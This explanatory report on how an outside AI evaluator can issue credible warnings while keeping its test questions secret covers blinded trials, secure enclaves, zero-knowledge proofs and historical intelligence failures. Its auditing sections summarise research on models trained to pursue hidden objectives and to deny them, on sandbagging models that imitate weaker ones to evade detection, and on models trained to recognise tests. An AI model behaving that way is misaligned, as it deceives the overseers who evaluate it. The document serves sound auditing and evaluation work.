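| 50 | 6% | 61% |
| 74 | 4% | 48% |
| 149 | 2% | 22% |

The last column shows the risk to an honest evaluator. If the rules allowed no false alarms, a method that wrongly flags one clean model in 100 would still fail a 74-model trial slightly more than half the time. The organizer should therefore use more models and allow a few false alarms.

Hit rates are just as uncertain in small trials. The nonprofit's test flagged 8 of 10 dangerous models, which is compatible with a true hit rate from about 44% to 97%. This uncertainty matters less, because the hit rate has less effect on how much people should believe a warning.

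All these figures depend on the models being independent. Seventy-four copies of one model with slightly different training are much easier to prepare than 74 different models, but a method that never raises a false alarm on that family might often raise one on another company's models. A good trial would use several families and report the results for each.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which was set up as a game. One group of researchers, the red team, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams tried to find out what it was.

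The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. The red team gave the model invented documents describing 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which was consistent with pursuing high scores by any means. The red team also trained it not to admit this.

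Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how the red team had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks up a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

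Most outside evaluators have the same limited access as the fourth team. The comparison among the teams is rough because there were only four, and they differed in members as well as access.

The game could not measure false alarms because it included no clean model. The teams also had good reason to expect a problem and to keep looking until they found it. An evaluator examining a real model has to be willing to report that it found nothing.

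Later that year, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave the same model to an AI agent. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the results of many attempts. Software can repeat a blinded test many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. An evaluator with a fully automatic method can therefore prove much more about it with the same effort.

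#### A game with clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial closer to the one an evaluator needs. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to identify which ones.

The blue team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Reading the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers imitated weaker models well. A little extra training on the test task, even with a single correct example, brought out the sandbaggers' full ability. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a tester who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly flagged some of them. Testing the method only on sandbaggers would not have revealed this problem.

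With five models, even a perfect result would have been weak evidence. Someone guessing would label all five correctly one time in 32.

### Are planted traits too easy to find?

The main objection to such trials is that a trait deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that developed naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues gave good evidence for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The training changed the models' internal activity so much that the researchers could often identify the subject even when the models were reading unrelated text. A method might do well in a trial by detecting these traces, then fail on a commercial model that has none.

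The organizer can weaken the traces by mixing ordinary text into the extra training, which Minder and colleagues found largely removed them. The organizer can also withhold the original model, since the evaluator would rarely have one for comparison in a real case. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, traits planted through invented documents were easier to find than traits planted through examples of the behavior. If a trial uses only one method of planting, its results may therefore depend more on that method than on the evaluator's skill.

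Planted traits can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the sandbagging game set out to defeat the testers and succeeded. When a model is good at biology because it was trained on many biology papers, nobody is hiding that ability, though a naturally deceptive model might hide its deception.

For dangerous abilities, the organizer could reverse the procedure by starting with a model that acquired the ability in ordinary training, then training similar models without the relevant texts as the clean versions. The ability would then have arisen naturally, but training whole models costs far more than altering copies. Any such trial also needs strict security, since the organizer would be keeping dangerous models.

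These answers reduce the objection but don't remove it. A regulator should treat the hit rate from a trial with planted traits as optimistic, and should have little confidence in a method that fails even there. The objection affects the false-alarm rate less, because that rate depends on the clean models. But the rate is reliable only to the extent that the trial's clean models resemble the ones companies sell.

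### What the trial gives away

A trial reveals something about the method even if the evaluator never explains it. An evaluator that needs copies of the models' files probably reads the models' internal activity, while one that only needs to send them messages probably uses prompts. The amount of time and computing power the trial takes narrows the possibilities further.

The pattern of mistakes reveals more about the method. Suppose the evaluator finds every model whose dangerous trait appears in English and misses every model whose trait appears only in computer code. The organizer then knows that the method misses traits in code, and a developer with the same information could make the trait appear only there. An organizer could even design the 20 models to find such weaknesses.

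The labels could also help someone defeat the method. A developer that had the 20 models and the evaluator's labels could study what the flagged models had in common, then adjust its own model until it resembled the unflagged ones. The accused developer should therefore not help run the trial, and the organizer should publish only the number of hits and false alarms. As with repeated scores, the organizer should also refuse repeated trials on slightly changed versions of the same models.

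An evaluator whose method uses secret prompts should run the models on its own computers, because otherwise the organizer's records will contain every prompt. The evaluator should return all its labels together at a time fixed in advance, so that nobody can tell which models took longest.

The organizer should announce each trial before it begins and publish every result. Otherwise an evaluator could enter five trials and mention only the best. If each trial has 20 models, an evaluator who guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring 16 or more at least once in five trials, compared with 0.6% in a single trial.

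Preparing and checking the models would probably take longer than the three weeks before the nonprofit's developer plans to release its model, so an evaluator that expects to rely on a secret method should enter a trial before it has anything to warn about.

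## Running a secret test on a secret model

A blinded trial can show that the nonprofit's method works on models an organizer has prepared. The nonprofit still has to ask the developer's model its 100 questions without letting the developer record them. Running the model on the nonprofit's computers would protect the questions, but the developer won't hand over a file so valuable to competitors and thieves.

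### The mutual privacy problem

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defines this problem with sets. Let *P* be the information that a party wants to keep private, and *R* the information it requires from the other party. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when neither of these overlaps is empty:

*P*(M) ∩ *R*(E) and *P*(E) ∩ *R*(M)

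Developers want to hide a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its design, its training data and sometimes exactly which version is running. An evaluator may need any of these, as well as a copy without safeguards. The developer may not need to read the test, but it wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and handles the model securely. The easiest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator does.

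The paper compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some Volkswagens had software that detected official tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows about every test and controls the model throughout.

Some developers promise certain customers that they will keep no records, but an evaluator can't check whether they keep that promise. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions, not on their fully private set.

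Developers may be able to help evaluators more if they can see the test. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. The paper replies that developers could provide much of that help by offering more access and information. This reply is stronger once an evaluator has found something, because the developer then has a reason to keep the test from working.

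A neutral go-between who sees both the test and the model would also solve the problem, if the two sides could agree on one. A secure enclave is hardware meant to fill that role.

### How an enclave works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the steps:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
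2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. Someone who owned the building and pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, called a measurement. The chip's signature on the list of hashes is an attestation.
4. Both sides check that the signature is genuine, that the report is fresh, and that every hash matches the software they expect. If the source code is public, they can build the software themselves and compare hashes.
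5. Each side encrypts its secret so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it in.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the result that both sides agreed on, and shuts down.

A matching hash shows which software is running, but that software could still copy the questions and send them out. Both sides therefore need to read all the code first, but a developer may consider its code for running the model a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

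### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first use of this technology to test one organization's secret commercial model with another's secret questions. An earlier trial in 2024 used GPT-2, an old public model, and five questions.

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts asked for harmful help with subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and judged them. OpenMined, which writes privacy software, provided the program that managed the exchange. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model, with its own private prompts.

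The enclave was a rented machine in Google's cloud, with Intel's memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100, a processor made for AI. Both sides verified the attestation before the weights and prompts went in through encrypted connections.

The paper puts the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from the test. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites other researchers' measurements on the same type of chip, which ran 2.9% slower when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% slower when handling one. Either slowdown would matter little for a single evaluation. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, which would be a bigger problem for a nonprofit with three weeks.

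They admit three gaps:

- Gemini relies on Google's own functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. It knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but each build uses private signing keys. An outsider who builds the same source can't reproduce the same hash.
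- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the owner of the computer, as long as that owner and the chipmaker don't collude. Here Google owned the computer, the model and part of the checking process. The arrangement probably protected the prompts well against accidents, such as a prompt ending up in a log and later in training data, but it gave AVERI much less protection against a company determined to cheat. An evaluator that expects cheating should ask to run the test on another company's cloud and have a third party verify the attestation.

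The paper reports that the test ran but gives no safety scores for Gemini. Half of its 30 authors work for Google. They had good reason to publish a demonstration of the method, but outsiders can't yet tell whether Google would also have let them publish an embarrassing result.

An accused developer can also refuse to take part. Without an enclave, the developer must either hand over its model or watch the test, so one side has to expose a real secret and a refusal reveals little. A cheap, well-checked enclave would weaken secrecy as an excuse, and a regulator could reasonably treat a refusal as a bad sign.

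### Attestable Audits

A warning also needs a result that outsiders can check. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to produce one. The auditor agrees on the test with a regulator, and the enclave runs it on the developer's model. The enclave then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log.

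With such a statement, a journalist could confirm that some fixed set of questions produced a score of 83 on some fixed model, without trusting the nonprofit or seeing the questions. If the nonprofit had published a hash of its questions beforehand, the journalist could also confirm that the test used those questions. But the enclave can attest only to scores that its own software assigns. AVERI's staff judged the answers in the Gemini test, so readers would have had to trust AVERI for any score.

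Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype in Amazon's cloud on ordinary processors (CPUs), because the enclaves they used had no AI chips. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and compressed each weight to 4 bits to save memory. The chip in the last row of the table ran the model at 16 bits.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
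|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| CPU with the same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| AI chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave.

Even so, if each of its 100 answers took 500 tokens, the nonprofit's whole test would cost about $3 and take seven and a half hours. The main obstacle was that a leading model would have been too large for the enclave. The Gemini test shows that enclaves can now include an AI chip, but it used only one. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models will need many machines working together.

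Compression is another weakness. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two don't behave identically. The compressed model might score 68 on the nonprofit's test when the full model would have scored 75, on the other side of the danger threshold.

Enclaves also depend on the chipmaker. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on them, including one from 2025 that gives the processor false information about where data sits in memory. They suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers so that readers can choose which one to trust. This makes the score more believable, but it also means the questions could leak from more places.

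### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else and without relying on a chipmaker. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is color-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. He shows them again, and Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and would be right half the time. She would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

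Modern versions can do this for computer programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can prove that it ran correctly and produced 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. A hash of the proof's contents replaces Ben's random choices, so anyone can check the proof later.

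#### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 Google used such a proof to support a warning. Its researchers had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimates that the attack would take minutes and need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Earlier estimates of the number of qubits were about 20 times higher.

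Google withheld the circuits, the lists of operations the quantum computer would carry out, because they would help attackers. But a claim without evidence could also do harm, since a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. Babbush and Neven wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that an unsubstantiated estimate can itself amount to an attack. Google consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof in place of the circuits.

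The secret input to the proof was a circuit, and the program was a simulator that anyone could read. The simulator ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and operations. The proof showed that Google had a circuit that passed and stayed within stated limits, such as 1,175 qubits.

According to Trail of Bits, a security firm, the program checked only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. The estimate that the attack would take minutes also depends on further calculations and on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built, and readers have to judge those for themselves.

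Trail of Bits then forged a proof of a better result than Google's by exploiting bugs in the simulator. One bug let a circuit label its most resource-intensive operations with invalid codes, so the simulator carried them out but didn't count them. Another let a circuit erase information, which a quantum circuit can't do. The forged proof claimed 1,164 qubits and none of the resource-intensive operations, and Google's original checking software accepted it. Google fixed the bugs in April, and its scientific claims still stand.

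The cryptography correctly proved that the program had run, but the program had bugs. Trail of Bits could find them only because Google had published the simulator, so an evaluator that uses such a proof should publish its checking program and invite people to attack it.

Craig Gidney, who found the original improvement, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with resource requirements similar to those of Google's secret ones about two months after Google's announcement. Schrottenloher had worked them out from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks "we should just publish openly," because announcing a hidden result draws attention to the problem, shows rivals that a solution exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten for it.

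These objections are strong when the secret is an idea that a clever outsider can rediscover, such as a new jailbreak or a new way of reading a model's internal activity. They apply less strongly to the nonprofit's 100 questions, because knowing that the questions exist doesn't help anyone work out what they are. And if the developer is due to release its model in three weeks, two months of secrecy would be long enough to finish a retest.

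### What it costs to prove a model's answer

A zero-knowledge proof could also show that a particular model gave a particular answer. The developer would publish a commitment to the model's weights and then prove that those weights produced the answer. This takes a lot of computation, because the proof has to cover all the arithmetic the model did.

Song reports that one earlier system, from 2024, took about an hour to prove a single run of a small version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and that another took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion. In April 2026, Bicakci still called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

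By November that was out of date. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about 6 cents. Proofs with this system take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But they aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which does keep the weights secret. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400 billion parameters at about 111 tokens a second on one chip. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the extra computing at 70 to 95 times the normal amount. By default, each proof covers only the next token the model would choose, which is enough for a multiple-choice question.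 At this speed, the developer could prove the answers to 100 questions of about 1,000 tokens each in less than 20 minutes.

Cost is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to proving the result of a single test, although it still is to proving every reply to every customer. The bigger problem for the nonprofit is that only the developer has the weights, so the developer has to run the proof and can read the questions as it does so. *Ensuring mutual privacy* noted in 2025 that earlier proposals for using such proofs in audits all assumed that the developer could see the audit. The method would suit the ten questions that the nonprofit has already given the developer, but not the 90 it is withholding.

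The proofs also concern a slightly different model from the one customers use. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding can vary from one run to the next. Solberg's version picked a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time. FlashProve's version did so 6.8% of the time on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

### What these tools leave unproved

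Even a perfect enclave would sign a score from a worthless test. Bicakci, writing about AI models that help judge grant applications, says attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision." The same limit applies to any test, so the nonprofit would still need its expert reviewers.

An enclave also can't stop a model from recognizing a test, because the model has to read the questions that the enclave hides from the developer. A developer could train its model to fail anything that looks like a biology exam, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

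A test in an enclave also doesn't prove that customers will get the tested model. The developer could submit a weaker model, or change the real one the next day. Schnabl and colleagues propose having customers talk to a model in another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the public log before answering. The developer would then need to serve its customers from enclaves, and even a genuine safety fix would change the hash and require a new test.

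Random checks would take less computation. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for 500 replies a day, and has to prove a random 1% of all its replies, chosen after it has committed to them. It would have less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed that day. Song proposes a system for such checks that works with a model's normal arithmetic. Its default settings would let a company skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass, and stricter settings make the checks take more computation.

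Finally, most people can't follow the mathematics. Trail of Bits warns that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. People who hear that a proof "verifies" are still taking someone's word for it, and in April the checking software accepted a forgery. Network operators believed in Kaminsky's flaw because critics who understood the details said it was real, and the public will probably believe an attested score for the same reason.

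Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will one day be as simple as the padlock in a web browser. People rely on the padlock without understanding it, and many think it means that a website is honest, when it only means that the connection is private. To avoid a similar misunderstanding, the nonprofit could write: "We tested the developer's model on our questions inside a sealed computer that neither we nor the developer could look into. The model got 83 out of 100 right. This method can't show whether our questions were good."

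The table compares these tools with commitments and blinded trials.

| Tool | What it proves | What it hides | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's ordinary interface, with a promise to keep no records | Nothing to outsiders | The weights, and the test if the developer keeps its promise | Trust in the developer |
| A commitment | That a file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed | The file | A dated copy of the hash in someone else's hands |
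| A blinded trial | How often a method is right about prepared models | Most of the method | An independent organizer and enough models |
| A neutral go-between | Whatever the go-between is willing to confirm | Each side's secret from the other | Someone both sides trust |
| A test in a secure enclave | Which software ran and, if the enclave signs the result, which model and test produced the score | The test from the developer, and the weights from the evaluator | The developer's cooperation, a trustworthy chipmaker, and code that both sides can check |
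| Enclaves for customers as well | That a reply came from the tested model | The weights, and customers' messages | Serving customers from enclaves, and a new test after every change |
| A zero-knowledge proof about a secret input | That the input passes a public check | The input | A checking program without serious bugs |
| A zero-knowledge proof of a model's answer | That a whole-number version of a committed model gave the answer | The weights | A developer that runs the proof and can see the question, and roughly 70 to 95 times the normal computing |

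## Getting the warning acted on and correcting it

Even a believable warning fails if it doesn't reach the people who can act, or doesn't tell them what to do. Keeping the detection method secret can cause both problems.

### Pearl Harbor

On December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft surprised the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages in a program code-named Magic. *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?*, an American study of the codebreaking, confirms that Washington kept the critical messages of that autumn from the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short. Officials feared that spies on the island would learn that the Americans had broken the codes. They had given decoding machines to Britain and to the Navy in the Philippines, but not to Hawaii, which they thought was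 the last place Japan would attack.

In one of these messages, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report at least twice a week on the ships in harbor and to take extra care to keep this secret. A congressional committee later decided that Kimmel and Short should have received the message. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946) quotes the committee's view that a paraphrase could have protected the source. The committee thought officials had come to value keeping the codebreaking secret more than the information it produced.

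It's uncertain whether the messages would have saved the fleet. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote in 1944 that only the last one mentioned plans against Hawaii, and that it reached his staff a day after the attack. General Charles Willoughby swore in 1945 that a competent intelligence officer would have recognized the target instantly, but he was speaking with hindsight. He was also intelligence chief to General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, where the Navy had a decoding machine. Japan still caught MacArthur's planes on the ground there, hours after MacArthur learned of Pearl Harbor.

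Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history *Pearl Harbor* gives the best-known explanation. She argued that the evidence was scattered among several agencies and lost in what she called noise, signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese attack on Siberia. Security rules kept some of the true signals from being shared, but nobody had put together the rest. On her account, sending Kimmel a pile of raw decrypts might only have given him more noise.

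The committee's other findings support this. Kimmel did learn in early December that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes, which nearly all the witnesses considered the clearest sign of war that week. He thought it unimportant and didn't tell Short. The Navy Department had assumed he would see what it meant, so the committee recommended sending such intelligence with "the best estimate of its significance." For more than six months, two admirals in Washington also assumed without checking that Kimmel was receiving Magic.

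Short received a warning on November 27 that Japan might attack at any moment. He replied that he had put his forces on alert against sabotage, and nobody in Washington told him that this wasn't enough.

### Crete

In May 1941 General Bernard Freyberg commanded the Allied forces on the Greek island of Crete. Two weeks before the Germans attacked, Ultra showed that their parachutists would try to seize three airfields. The Germans landed on May 20, took the airfield at Maleme the next day and then captured the island.

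In *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to the editor of The Spectator, Freyberg's son blamed a rule that commanders must never act on Ultra alone. He wrote that his father had wanted to move troops from the beaches to the airfields, but General Archibald Wavell, his superior in Cairo, forbade it. London would supposedly rather lose Crete than the secrecy of Ultra. The son had a May 8 letter from Wavell about Ultra, but he relied heavily on what his father had told him shortly before dying in 1963.

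Ralph Bennett, who wrote some of the signals to Freyberg, acknowledges a dispute over how this intelligence was used. *The Battle of Crete 1941* (Lenihan, 2016) gives evidence on both sides. A court of inquiry's report mentions another plan for defending Maleme that nobody carried out, which fits the son's story. But General Maitland Wilson had recently used Ultra in Greece without a second source, and there is no evidence that anyone had forbidden it.

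Freyberg's own messages also raise doubts. According to his son, he warned Wavell on May 12 that he couldn't hold Crete unless the rule changed. But Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, quotes a message Freyberg sent Wavell four days later, saying he trusted that "Crete will be held" with the navy's help. He may have been trying to sound more confident than he was. In any case, the rule can't explain the whole defeat. NZHistory's *The Controversies* describes several other errors, including one by the officer at Maleme, who gave up the hill above the airfield because he wrongly thought the Germans had overrun two of his companies.

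Lenihan found other failures that don't depend on the disputed story. Several signals seem never to have reached Freyberg, including one on May 21 reporting that Maleme's airfield was usable and the area to its west was clear of defenders. The officers who wrote the signals also mixed their own guesses with the decrypted text. One forecast was that 10,000 German troops would come by sea, and Freyberg had troops on the beaches partly to meet them, but only two battalions set out.

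The nonprofit should therefore label which parts of its warning are test results and which are guesses. If it normally waits for a second piece of evidence before warning anyone, it should name someone who can waive that rule within a day. Officials in London could have relaxed the Ultra rule, but the power to waive a rule does little good if nobody who holds it understands the harm a delay will do.

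### The Yom Kippur War

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur. Israeli intelligence had seen many signs that they were preparing. But its analysts firmly believed that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. They interpreted the troop movements as exercises.

Betts (1978) reports in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the May threat seriously, but no war came. He later complained that after that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, so he couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right.

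Betts argued that nobody can eliminate intelligence failures. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so reorganizing the analysts doesn't solve the problem. Most remedies also create new problems. Before the October 1973 war, officials disregarded fresh signs of attack because they contradicted the finished assessment. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American officials relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. A rule against one of these mistakes would make the other more likely.

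Later work is somewhat more hopeful. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl compared intelligence failures with attacks that governments had prevented. He found that broad warnings rarely led to action. The warnings that worked gave precise details of a particular attack to leaders who were ready to listen.

Before the Battle of Midway in June 1942, for example, codebreakers told the Pacific Fleet where and roughly when Japan would strike, and the fleet was waiting. Marshall wrote that without the decrypts, American forces would almost certainly have been about 3,000 miles away. But the attack on Pearl Harbor six months earlier had also left the fleet's commanders much readier to believe a warning, so the precision of the intelligence was not the only reason they acted on it.

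Dahl's finding is awkward for an evaluator with a secret method, because sanitizing a warning removes this kind of detail. The nonprofit can still specify the model, the ability, the release date and what it wants done without revealing a test question.

### How much false alarms cost

Elazar's experience is only one case. Tornado warnings provide much more data, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three quarters are false alarms.

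*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. An increase in the ratio of one standard deviation, a measure of how much areas typically differ, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

(This ratio isn't the same as a test's false-alarm rate. The nonprofit's rate is only 4%, but in the earlier example about 49% of its warnings are false.)

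A more recent survey of people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect on how they responded to tornado warnings. The actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they took shelter, and people's guesses about the ratio were unrelated to the actual figure. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

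People may act differently in a storm than they report in a survey, which is a reason to prefer the casualty figures. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't fully account for. It's also hard to see how a false-alarm ratio that residents don't know could make them less likely to heed warnings, unless they get a rough sense of it from experience.

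AI developers and regulators will know an evaluator's record, since each will receive only a few warnings and will remember the wrong ones. They also give up more when they act on a warning. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, whereas the month's delay in the example costs $50 million. False alarms will therefore probably hurt the nonprofit more than they hurt weather forecasters.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning, so they missed more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. An evaluator can also ask for a less disruptive response. If it asks for a week to test the safety filters, a false alarm disrupts the developer much less than if it asks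 for a ban.

Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier research in which tornado warnings reduced deaths most when they came 10 to 15 minutes before the tornado. With much longer notice, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people decided that nothing was coming. If the harm from an AI model might take a year to appear, the warning should say so, or people may conclude after a month without harm that it was wrong.

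### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version. It feared people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

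Some researchers accused OpenAI of hype, and the press often shortened its position to "too dangerous to release." In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the model, which had cost about $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people had given the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller version OpenAI released in August, so continuing to withhold the full model provided very little protection.

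The fear was probably exaggerated for GPT-2, since similar models were available from August and the flood of fake news didn't come. The quiet nine months don't prove that the fear was baseless, because OpenAI was withholding the full model for most of that time. Covert influence campaigns did later use language models, though much stronger ones.

Skeptics have often brought up GPT-2 when an AI company calls a new model dangerous, so the GPT-2 warning probably made people less likely to believe later ones. Nobody seems to have measured how much. Governments and companies have taken some later warnings very seriously, including the encryption warnings of December 2026, so the damage was limited.

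OpenAI set a review date and kept to it, but it never said in advance how much misuse would justify holding the model back for longer. Each side could therefore claim afterwards that it had been right.

### Making the request

The nonprofit should open its warning by saying what action it wants, who should take it and by when. In the example, it asks the developer to delay the release from December 4 to January 4 so that someone can test the safety filters.

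Ideally, the developer would have agreed before the test that a score above 70 would lead to this delay. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), that people tend to hold back until they are certain a crisis has come, when it is normally too late. An agreed threshold commits people to acting before they are sure. It also keeps the response from depending on who is winning arguments that week, which was Elazar's problem.

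A developer might accept only a threshold that it expects its model to stay below. The regulator could then set the threshold where it expects the harm averted to outweigh the drawbacks of acting. The agreement should bind the nonprofit as well. If the model scores 68, the nonprofit may still publish its worries, but it has to say that the model stayed below the agreed threshold.

The nonprofit should then check that each recipient understands the warning. It could ask the developer and the regulator to confirm receipt within two days and state in their own words what they plan to do. If the developer replies that it has added a line to its terms of use, the nonprofit can say at once that this isn't what it asked for. It should also record who has read which version, because after Pearl Harbor nobody could establish which officials had seen which decrypts.

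The timetable might look like this:

| Date | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The nonprofit and the developer | Agree on the threshold, the delay and who will hear an appeal |
| November 16 | The nonprofit | Sends the warning and the request |
| November 18 | The developer and the regulator | Confirm receipt and state what they plan to do |
| November 23 | The developer | Accepts the delay or appeals |
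| November 30 | The appeal panel | Announces its decision |
| January 4 | The regulator | Lets the delay end, or extends it and gives reasons |

### Hearing an appeal

The nonprofit estimates that about half of its warnings will be wrong, so the developer needs a fair way to contest one. The appeal should go to people neither side controls, such as a panel both accepted before the test. The panel can read all 100 questions at the nonprofit's office and give the developer a written summary of its reasons.

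The developer might argue that the nonprofit marked answers wrongly or tested an old version of the model, that the filters stop the dangerous answers, or that the answers wouldn't help an attacker. It can support most of these claims with its own evidence. The release stays on hold until the panel decides, so the developer can't win by stalling, and the panel's deadline keeps the nonprofit from doing so.

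A new test by someone else may not settle the matter. If it finds the model harmless, the regulator's estimate falls from 24% to 6%, as calculated earlier, and the regulator should end the delay. The nonprofit's estimate should fall from 51% to 18%, still above the 10% at which it considers a month's delay worthwhile. A third test that also found the model harmless would lower the nonprofit's estimate to about 4%. The two sides should agree beforehand on how many such results will end the dispute, because otherwise the nonprofit could keep asking for another test.

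### Publishing corrections and outcomes

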